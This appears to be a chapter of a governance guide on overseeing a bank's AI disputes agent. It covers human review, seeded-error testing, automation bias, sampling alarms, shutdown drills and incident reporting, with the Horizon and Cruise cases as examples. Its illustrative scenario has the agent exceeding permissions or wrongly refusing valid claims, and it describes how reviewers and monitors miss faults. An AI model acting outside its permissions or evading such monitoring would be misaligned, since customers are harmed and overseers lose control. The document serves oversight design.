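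Even plentiful records can prove inadequate when somebody needs them. The bank can test its records by rebuilding cases. Every quarter, somebody from outside the disputes team receives 60 claim numbers and reconstructs each case from the records alone. She writes down what the agent received, which versions ran, what it did, who approved the decision and what the customer got. She then compares her account with the payment system and the letter in the customer's app.

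She should draw the 60 cases at random from the list of claims received, not from the log, which would leave out any case with no record. Some should be several years old, to check that the bank can still open the files. She should not ask the engineers for help, since they may have left by the time of a real investigation.

Suppose she rebuilds 57 of the 60 decisions. In two of the other cases, the system did not record which files the reviewer opened, and in the third it cited a version of the policy that nobody could find. The failure rate is 5%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Even if she had rebuilt all 60, the true rate could still be up to 5%. The missing policy matters most, because every claim the agent decided under it will have the same gap.

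### The Post Office and the computer that courts presumed right

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting.

The law had recently changed in the Post Office's favour. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred computer documents from criminal trials without proof that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer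 evidence*. The commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and Law Gazette describes a concern that prosecutions could fail simply because evidence did not meet technical requirements. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, most of them after the Horizon software was first used in 1996. The increase meant either that subpostmasters had become far more dishonest just as the software arrived or that the software was faulty.

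Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon was reliable, while the accused subpostmasters had no means of proving it was at fault. The same imbalance ruined people in the civil courts. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, represented himself in 2007 in a dispute over a shortfall of about £25,000. He blamed Horizon but lost the case. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

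In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon contained errors that could create apparent shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which ran the system, could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash chain would have revealed edits to old entries, but not a new entry that somebody at Fujitsu added in a subpostmaster's name. Nor would it have revealed the software errors, because Horizon recorded the wrong figures from the start.

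The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

The presumption still applies, even though the convictions were overturned. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the UK government asked whether it was still fit for purpose and proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not text messages or photographs that a device stores. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption by statute. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters,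 told the House that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, was more worried about the burden. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. This worry is reasonable, because a speeding prosecution might then need an expert on the camera. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. But the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June and mostly in force since 5 October, left the treatment of computer evidence unchanged. The presumption therefore still appears to apply in December 2026. Parallel Parliament also records a question about whether the civil courts' rules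 would follow.

The US federal courts are considering a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the test for expert evidence to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. A senior committee approved the proposal for publication in June 2025, and the evidence committee reviewed it in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

In an ordinary card dispute, the example bank cannot rely on any presumption, because the Payment Services Regulations put the burden of proof on the bank. But if the bank reports the customer to the police for making a false claim, the prosecution could offer the agent's records as the output of a computer that the court presumes was working. The customer would then have to find the fault in a system she has never seen. In that case, the bank should hand over the whole record, including failed searches, along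 with the agent's measured error rates and the known weaknesses from the sign-off, so that her lawyer doesn't have to guess where the fault might be.

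## Overseeing the agent in use and stopping it

The sign-off shows how the disputes agent performed on past claims. Customers, fraudsters and the provider's software all change afterwards, so the bank has to keep checking the agent while it works, and somebody has to be able to switch it off.

### What human approval costs

The bank could have staff approve every decision. At four minutes each, 10,000 decisions a month would take 667 hours, or about five full-time staff. Four minutes is long enough to read the claim and the agent's reasons, but not to open all the records behind them. A thorough check would take nine minutes per decision, or 1,500 hours a month. Clerks could decide every claim without an agent in 1,667 hours, so thoroughly checking every decision would save only 167 hours a month.

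The sign-off therefore requires approval only for refusals, which gives two reviewers about nine minutes for each one. If a fault adds 30 refusals a day, that falls to about six minutes, so they check less thoroughly as errors increase. The bank can prevent this by capping each reviewer at 50 refusals a day and leaving the rest in a queue, which also gives an early sign of a fault if it grows.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

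A seeded error is a known mistake that the bank places among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If the bank plants 50 wrongful refusals in a quarter and reviewers catch 30, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). The bank would need about 370 seeded errors to measure the rate to within five percentage points.

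If the agent gets 1% of decisions wrong and people with this catch rate check them all, the error rate after review is

1% × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4%

In a month of 10,000 claims, 40 errors would get through instead of 100. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number could be anywhere from 26 to 55.

The average catch rate can also hide poor detection of one type of error. The reviewers might have caught all 20 refusals in which the agent misread a date, but only 10 of the 30 in which it treated a correct passcode as proof of consent. The bank should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error. It should copy its seeds from mistakes the agent made in testing, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. When a reviewer misses a seed, the software has to hold back the letter. The bank also needs to count the correct refusals that reviewers overturn, since a reviewer could catch every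 seed by overturning every refusal.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The bank's reviewers are closer to the second situation, and their job gets harder as the agent makes fewer errors.

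### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so their experience protected them only partly.

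Those radiologists had few images to review and knew that researchers were watching. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company through 28 months of ordinary work. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they made to its software. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

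| Share of software changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled, because there were too many AI-authored changes. Reviewers do not seem to have been careless with AI's work in particular, since after the company set its target, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get through review.

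The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That could mean the lost reviews had not been catching much, or that the defects have yet to surface. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, because reversals miss many defects. The result is also less reassuring for a bank, since a software company can undo a bad change, but a customer who is wrongly refused may give up.

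They advise organisations to plan review capacity as carefully as output, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rarely decide a case themselves may get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

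The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the later months (1,382 in all, counting those with AI), and tired doctors may find less. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose skill. It is at least as plausible that the doctors' attention changed because they had got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something.

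About 60% of leaders in financial services worry that over-reliance on AI may hold back their employees' judgement and critical thinking, according to a Mondaq article. The bank can guard against this by giving its clerks 300 randomly chosen claims a month to decide without the agent. At ten minutes each, that takes only 50 hours. The clerks stay in practice, and the bank gets a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

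### Reviewers who cannot really object

According to *Governing Agentic AI in GRC* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), a supplier's article on governance, risk and compliance, the FCA found in its October 2026 guidance that oversight in some firms had become a box-ticking exercise. Some reviewers had no authority to overrule the AI, or lacked the information or ability to challenge it.

A reviewer in that position may still become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and protecting the organisation behind the system. One case in her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators assumed the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling, and many early accounts blamed them.

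The bank's log would show that Reviewer 14 approved a wrongful refusal, but perhaps not that he had 90 seconds to review it, saw only the agent's summary and had been told off for slowing the queue. Testing reviewers with planted errors gives him some protection. If the reviewers as a group miss 40% of those errors, one miss is ordinary for that job, and the executive who designed the job has to explain the miss.

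### When human review is worth its cost

In an ordinary month, the bank's two reviewers look like poor value. An agent that stays within its limit proposes fewer than ten wrongful refusals a month, and the reviewers catch about six of them. Each one they catch takes 50 hours of work and saves a customer about £150.

Reviewers are far more useful in a bad month. If a faulty update adds 30 wrongful refusals a day, reviewers with a 60% catch rate stop about 18 on the first day, compared with the six or so they normally overturn in a month. Even mediocre reviewers are therefore a good way to detect a fault. If their involvement is meaningful, it also keeps the refusals from being solely automated decisions under data protection law. Several firms that worked with the FCA on AI in cyber security still considered human oversight critical even as they automated more, according to the legal blog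 Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI outperformed people. So reviewers should spend their time on questions they answer better than the agent, such as whether a customer sounds coached.

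Sweden's MASAI trial tested such a division of work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system first scored the risk. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest, so a person still looked at every mammogram. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

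The bank's reviewers need the original records on screen, not just the agent's summary. They need permission to overturn a refusal without asking a manager, and they shouldn't have speed targets. They should also expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

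Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's, but this helps less than one might expect. When Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who recorded their decision first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

A second AI model can help as an extra reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. As with AI graders, adding models would therefore give the bank fewer independent opinions than adding people.

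### A weekly sample

Nobody approves the refunds, so the bank has to monitor them in another way. Each week, experts recheck a random 400 of the roughly 1,870 refunds that the agent pays. The acceptance criteria tolerate errors in up to 1% of refunds, so an agent right at the limit would produce about four errors in the sample. The bank sets an alarm at nine. The chance of a false alarm is

P(9 or more) = 1 − Σ C(400, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 8

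which is about 2%, or one week a year. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the same formula with 0.02 and 0.98 gives a 41% chance of an alarm in any given week. The bank would therefore notice after 1 ÷ 0.41 weeks on average, or about two and a half. It could set the alarm elsewhere:

| Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate each week | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | About 6 a year | 69% | 1½ weeks |
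| 9 errors | About 1 a year | 41% | 2½ weeks |
| 11 errors | About 1 in 7 years | 18% | 5½ weeks |

If the error rate doubles, the bank makes about 19 extra wrong refunds a week. Over two and a half weeks that is about 46, which cost £6,900 at £150 each. The fault also has a 12% chance of lasting more than four weeks without an alarm. A fault that raised the error rate to 10% would almost certainly set off the alarm at the first sample, but by then the bank would have made about 170 extra errors, costing about £25,000. For large faults, the wait until the next sample therefore matters more than the alarm threshold.

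The sample of 400 claims is too small to check the 0.1% limit on wrongful refusals, because at that rate it would contain fewer than one on average. The bank can instead estimate the number of wrongful refusals from those the reviewers overturn. If reviewers rightly overturn 14 refusals in a quarter and catch 60% of the wrongful ones, the agent proposed about 23 (14 ÷ 0.6), which is within the limit of 30 for 30,000 claims. If they catch only 45%, the agent proposed about 31 and exceeded the limit. Even at the 60% rate, about nine customers received a wrongful refusal, and the bank does not know which ones. To find them, experts should start by rereading the approved refusals that most resemble the 14.

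### Finding faults sooner

Doubling the sample to 800 refunds, with the alarm set at 15 errors, would cut the average delay in detecting a doubled error rate to about 1.6 weeks. It would also double the experts' work from 67 hours a week to 133, the equivalent of nearly four full-time staff. Several other methods work better and take less of the experts' time.

The bank can check the refusal rate every day, since the software already counts every decision. On a normal day the agent refuses about 67 of 333 claims. The faulty weekend update would have raised that to about 97. An alarm set at 85 refusals would go off by chance on fewer than one day in 100 and would have had a better than 90% chance of catching the update on its first day, after 30 wrongful refusals. Real claims vary more than this calculation assumes, for example after a data breach at a large shop, so the manager would see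 a few more false alarms.

The bank can also run the agent every night on 200 old claims with settled answers. If the provider has changed the model without changing its version number, some of the agent's answers will probably change too, and the bank will know before the morning's claims arrive. The test is a poor measure of accuracy on new claims, because engineers will have fixed the agent's errors on the old ones.

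The experts can also check more of the cases where errors are most likely. Suppose a tenth of refunds involve theft and the agent gets 2% of those wrong. A fault then raises that to 12%, doubling the overall error rate from 1% to 2%. A random sample of 400 refunds contains only about 40 theft cases. If the experts instead check all 190 or so of the week's theft refunds and 210 of the others, they will find about 22 errors among the theft cases, up from about four, and the alarm is almost certain to go off in the first week. This works only if the fault is where the bank expected it. A fault among the other refunds would take longer to find because fewer of them are checked, so the bank should keep checking some of them.

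### What ends an approval

The FCA calls the approach it wants for agents "continuous, conditional assurance", according to Few-Wiegratz. A system that was safe at launch may behave differently at scale, under stress or after a change to the underlying model. The disputes agent's sign-off already expires when its model, instructions, tools or types of claim change. The bank might expand that into these rules:

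| Event | What the bank does at once | What it needs before the agent regains its authority |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stays on the approved version, or sends claims to staff | New tests against all the criteria and a new sign-off |
| New tool | Keeps the tool switched off | Tests that include failed searches and hostile text |
| New customer group | Lets the agent only draft for that group | Enough of the group's claims to show that the agent meets the limits |
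| Breached limit on errors | Has staff approve every decision of that kind | A cause, a fix and a new test |
| Action outside permissions, even if blocked | Stops the agent | An explanation that the validator accepts |

Testing a new model version takes at least 2,995 claims and about 200 hours of experts' time. If the provider releases a version every month, the bank would need more than one full-time expert to test them all. It will probably do better to test two versions a year and skip the others, which requires a contract that keeps the old version available. A security flaw may force the bank to switch versions sooner, in which case the agent can go back to drafting until the tests are complete.

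Small edits cause more arguments than larger ones. An engineer who rewords one sentence in a letter will not want to wait for a full test, and often does not need one. But rewording a sentence in the agent's instructions can affect decisions unrelated to the letter. The validator should decide how much testing an edit needs, because the engineer wants the edit to go live.

An alarm from the weekly sample is weaker evidence of a problem than an action outside permissions, because an agent with an error rate right at the limit would trigger one about once a year. The bank can have staff approve refunds for a few days while experts check another 400. If the experts find four errors, the alarm was probably chance. The bank has to set this procedure in advance, because after an alarm the team will find a reason to dismiss each of the nine errors.

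### Who may stop the agent

The bank should let any reviewer, as well as the three managers named in the inventory, pause the agent for an hour, because reviewers will often see a fault first. A needless pause delays about 14 claims. Restarting the agent after a full stop should require two people, including the validator, because by then there will be pressure to clear the backlog.

The losses at the US trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 show why automated systems need a plan for stopping them. On 1 August, the firm put new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending orders by mistake. Staff had received 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Over about 45 minutes,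 the firm sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm had no adequate written procedures for such an incident.

The disputes agent moves money much more slowly, but Albu reports that agents acting at speed and scale are the FCA's main concern too. The stop has to work in systems the agent does not control. If the payment and mailing systems reject its login, the agent can do nothing more, whatever the model generates.

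Few-Wiegratz proposes a test in which someone stops the agent, reverses its last three actions and leaves a record of doing so. The bank could fail this test even with good software, because nobody can unsend a letter. It could pass by holding every refund and letter for two hours. A duty manager who stopped the agent at 3 p.m. could then cancel everything held since 1 p.m., and the delay would rarely make the bank miss the next-day deadline for refunds.

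The bank should practise stopping the agent every quarter, without warning, and again after any change to the model or the agent's permissions. In an illustrative drill on a Saturday evening, the duty manager takes 22 minutes to stop the agent, including 14 spent looking for someone who knows which login to block. Three customers are left with a refund but no letter, because she stops the agent between the two steps. The bank can fix the first problem with a page of instructions and the second with a list of half-finished cases.

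### Who does the work meanwhile

In a briefing on the Mills Review, the law firm CMS asks whether a firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services. For the example bank, that depends on staffing. Without the agent, it needs 11 clerks. If it has kept only six people who can do the work, the backlog grows by about 220 claims each working day.

The bank may not have to switch everything off. If the fault lies in how the agent applies the rules, the agent may still be safe to use for collecting records. Staff who start from a complete file might need only four minutes a claim, and at that pace five of them could keep up. If a new model version caused the fault, the bank can return to the last approved version, as long as the provider still runs it. CMS also advises firms to avoid being locked in to one supplier, but another company's model helps in an emergency only if the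 bank has already tested it against the criteria.

If none of this is possible, the staff should take claims of unauthorised payments first, because of the deadline. The bank could also pay every claim under £500 without assessing it, but only for a day or two, because fraudsters would notice. That would cost about £10,000 a day in refunds it does not owe, which may be better than leaving hundreds of theft victims without their money.

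### What the board should see each quarter

Directors need enough information to tell whether the agent is still working as the executive promised. PA Consulting warns that boards and committees can receive overly positive reports that play down exceptions. With such reports, a firm can name its accountable executive after a failure but cannot show what she knew or challenged. Regulation Tomorrow suggests that senior leaders may need to understand better how AI affects risk and dependence on suppliers.

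One page is enough if it includes the bad news. An illustrative one for the disputes agent might show:

| Measure | This quarter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals the agent proposed | About 23, possibly 19 to 31 | Limit: fewer than 30 |
| Wrongful refusals that reached customers | About 9, possibly 5 to 17 | 6 last quarter |
| Seeded errors that reviewers caught | 30 of 50 | 36 of 50 last quarter |
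| Average time per refusal | 7 minutes | 9 minutes last quarter |
| Wrong refunds in the weekly samples | 49 of 5,200, or 0.9% | Limit: below 1% |
| Alarms | 1; a second sample found 4 errors | 0 last quarter |
| Clerks' error rate without the agent | 2.7% of 900 claims | 3% before launch |
| Changes | 1 model version rejected after testing | None last quarter |
| Stop drill | 22 minutes | Target: 10 minutes |
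| Rules the executive waived | None | 1 last quarter |

The page should come with the full record of at least one case that went wrong, and the validator, rather than the project team, should choose the case. Directors will learn more from the details of a real case, such as a refused customer's letter, than from another percentage.

A careful director would ask about the reviewers. The number of seeded errors they caught fell from 36 to 30, which could easily be chance with only 50 seeds. But they also spent two minutes less on each refusal, and wrongful refusals may already exceed the limit. The board might ask the chief operating officer to hire a third reviewer or explain why she does not need one, and the minutes should record her answer.

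## Investigating and reporting an incident

When an agent has harmed customers, the bank has to stop or restrict it, preserve the records, find everyone affected, notify the authorities, establish the causes, compensate people and decide whether to restart the agent. These steps overlap. Some notification deadlines expire within hours, before anyone knows the cause, and a customer who is owed £180 should not have to wait for the investigation to finish.

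Suppose a faulty update, like the one that led the agent to refuse 300 valid claims in ten days, goes unnoticed for 17 days (all details are illustrative). One Saturday the provider replaces the model but keeps the old version number, so the update passes the bank's version check. The agent starts treating a correct passcode as proof of consent and wrongly refuses 30 claims a day. The bank's two reviewers are on sick leave, and the chief operating officer has waived their approval of refusals for a month. Engineers have not yet built the daily alarm on refusals or the nightly test on old claims. On the third Monday, a complaints clerk opens her fourth letter that week from a customer who lost money through a phone the customer had never seen.

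### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

The duty manager stops the agent at 11 a.m., before he knows the cause. Refunds might be wrong too, so staff make the decisions and the agent only collects records until experts have checked some of the refunds.

The bank then has to preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything. The provider's engineers will want to restore the old model at once, and if they delete the faulty one, nobody can test it. The bank asks the provider in writing that day to keep both models and its log of when each computer switched between them. It also suspends its own deletion schedule, copies the decision records and asks its auditor to verify the hash chain.

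Some of the most useful evidence is outside the log. The staff rota, the waiver, the weekly refusal figures and the messages about them will show what the bank's managers knew. These records are also the easiest to lose, for example if the office chat system deletes messages after 30 days.

One person should start a timeline straight away, with separate columns for when each event happened and when the bank learned of it. Several legal deadlines run from the moment an organisation becomes aware of a problem. If staff reconstruct that moment a month afterwards, they will be tempted to record it as later than it was.

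### Finding everyone affected

The bank would normally find the affected claims by searching for the model version, but every record has the same version number, so it has to search by time. The provider's log shows that its computers switched models between 10 p.m. on Friday and 4 a.m. on Saturday. The bank searches from 10 p.m. and finds 1,643 refusals, about 510 more than usual for such a period.

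In 620 of these cases, the records contain a correct passcode and a sign of theft, such as a new phone. Experts reopen these first and find 492 wrong refusals. They also read the other 1,023, because stopping there would assume they already understood the fault, and find 18 more wrong refusals, in which the only sign of theft was something the customer had written. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,643 takes about 274 hours. The experts also check 400 randomly chosen refunds and find no more errors than in a normal week.

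The mailing system, however, sent 1,655 refusal letters, so 12 customers received a refusal for which the bank has no decision record. About 31% of the recorded refusals were wrong, which suggests roughly four of the 12 were too. But the bank doesn't know which ones, and the missing cases may not be typical. For example, if the log failed on long files, all 12 could be complicated thefts.

The bank can try to rebuild these cases from the payment, device and delivery systems. Where it still can't prove that the customer consented, it has to refund her. Refunding all 12 at £180 each would cost £2,160, probably less than the staff time needed to rebuild the files. The bank must still find out why the records are missing. It should also check the list of claims received against letters and refunds, to find anyone who received neither.

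### Whom to notify, and by when

The deadlines depend on what kind of incident it was, and a single failure can start several clocks.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA's general notification rules | Serious matters, including a failure that could seriously harm a customer | The firm becomes aware, or has information that reasonably suggests a problem | Immediately | Yes |
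| Payment Services Regulations 2017 | A major operational or security incident | The firm detects it | First report within four hours | Probably too small to count as major |
| New UK incident-reporting rules | An operational incident that meets a reporting threshold | The incident meets the threshold | Depends on the type of firm and report | Not until 18 March 2027 |
| UK GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible | Only if data also leaked or were lost |
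| DORA | A major technology incident at an EU financial firm | The firm classifies it as major | Four hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; an update 72 hours after the first report; a final report a month after the update | Only through an EU subsidiary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider becomes aware of the incident | As soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, within 15 days at most; ten for a death, two for the widest harm | Probably not, since the agent is probably not high-risk |

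Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty starts when the postponed high-risk rules do, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

A wrongful refusal is not in itself a personal data breach, because a breach requires a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys data. If some of the letters had quoted another customer's purchases, the bank would have had 72 hours to tell the ICO.

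The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) replaces several UK reporting systems with one that the FCA shares with the PRA and the Bank of England. A March 2026 note by CMS says payment firms will use it too. The briefing *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting* says that about 90% of the firms regulated by the FCA alone will file "standard" reports, while others face "enhanced" reporting. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* explains that firms must also keep a register of their important suppliers and notify regulators of significant changes to those arrangements. The disputes agent's provider could well belong on that register.

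Staff may not recognise wrongful refusals as an operational incident. The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* says that 98% of the operational incidents reported to the regulator in a year related to technology and cyber issues. People associate such reports with outages and attacks, but during these 17 days every system at the bank was running and every customer got a prompt reply.

The bank should telephone the FCA on Monday afternoon, even though it has few answers. It can say that it has stopped the agent, that the agent may have wrongly refused several hundred customers, that it does not know why, and that it will call again on Wednesday. If it waits until it has an exact number, it will have known about the harm for a week without telling its regulator.

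### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Cruise later explained that the taxi's software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, so the car pulled forward with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her.

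Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had informed the authorities. In the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, the firm found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. What Cruise disclosed depended on the audience:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What it said about the dragging |
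|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that stopped just before its car hit the woman | Nothing |
| Mayor's office, California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA | It played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video | Nothing, at the first meetings |
| City police, fire and transport departments | The full video | Employees say they discussed it fully |
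| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | Nothing; employees say it declined an offer to see the video | Nothing, at first |

In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Investigators could not establish which video the DMV saw, but NHTSA received a full copy within hours. Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Fortune (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's criticism of Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators.

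The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November, other leaders left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff. Some of the consequences would have followed even if Cruise had been completely open:

| Consequence | Source |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
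| Recall of 950 cars to change what they do after a collision | The crash |
| Suspension of the driverless permit | Both: the DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information |
| Departures and job cuts | Both, largely through the suspension |
| $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission | Incomplete disclosure |
| $1.5 million to NHTSA | Incomplete disclosure |
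| $500,000 criminal fine | A false report |

The state commission could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million, and Cruise first offered $75,000, according to another Fortune (2024) report. The separate NHTSA penalty, also $1.5 million, was for reports that left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The three disclosure penalties total about $2.1 million, far less than Cruise lost by taking its cars off the road. Nobody can say whether the DMV would have suspended the whole service over the crash alone, and it might have only imposed restrictions while Cruise fixed the software.

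Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody at Cruise had meant to deceive regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm instead blamed failings including poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Ten months later, however, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the officials they met, a serious weakness in an investigation of what those officials could have learned.

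The example bank could make Cruise's mistake by sending the FCA 1,643 decision records and waiting for questions. Those records would contain every relevant fact, but the FCA would have to find those facts itself. The bank's first sentence should say that the agent has been refusing refunds to victims of theft, which is the worst fact the bank knows.

### Tracing the causes to decisions

Once the urgent calls are over, investigators can work out why the fault reached customers and lasted 17 days. For each decision that contributed, they can estimate how many wrongful refusals there would have been if somebody had decided differently:

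| Possible cause | What the records show | Who decided | Wrongful refusals otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The agent refused claims without approval | Chief operating officer, who waived it | About 12 |
| Wrong criteria | The criteria required more evidence than a passcode | Not a cause | 510 |
| Weak test | Nobody had set up the nightly test on old claims | Head of engineering, who postponed it | Up to 30 |
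| Failed oversight | The first week had 680 refusals instead of 470; the disputes manager put this down to a data breach at a shop | Disputes manager | 210 |
| Supplier change | The provider replaced the model without notice | Provider, and the bank's buyers, who gave up the right to test new versions | None |

The figure of 12 assumes that reviewers would have caught 18 of the first day's 30 wrongful refusals and that the bank would have stopped the agent that evening. The refusals that each control would have prevented add up to far more than 510, because any one of these controls would have stopped most of the harm. So the provider cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the missing alarm, nor can the chief operating officer by blaming the provider.

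Investigators should examine her waiver most closely, because the sign-off relied on reviewers to approve refusals. The waiver would have been easier to defend if she had confirmed that the alarm was working or had sent refusals to clerks for the month. Investigators should ask who told her about the sick leave, what alternatives she considered, and whether a cost target had left the bank with only two reviewers.

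If the criteria themselves had defined a correct passcode as proof of consent, restoring the old model would have changed nothing, and the bank would have had to search back to the day it adopted that rule.

A useful finding would be that the provider changed the model under an old version number, that the bank had no independent way to detect this, and that its chief operating officer had suspended the reviews that would have exposed it. "The model made a mistake" is not a finding, because it is true of every wrong refusal, including those within the bank's limit, and so cannot explain why this month was worse than the last. It also fits all five rows of the table equally well and gives the bank nothing to change except the model. The bank knew before launch that the model would make mistakes, which is why it designed the reviews and alarms.

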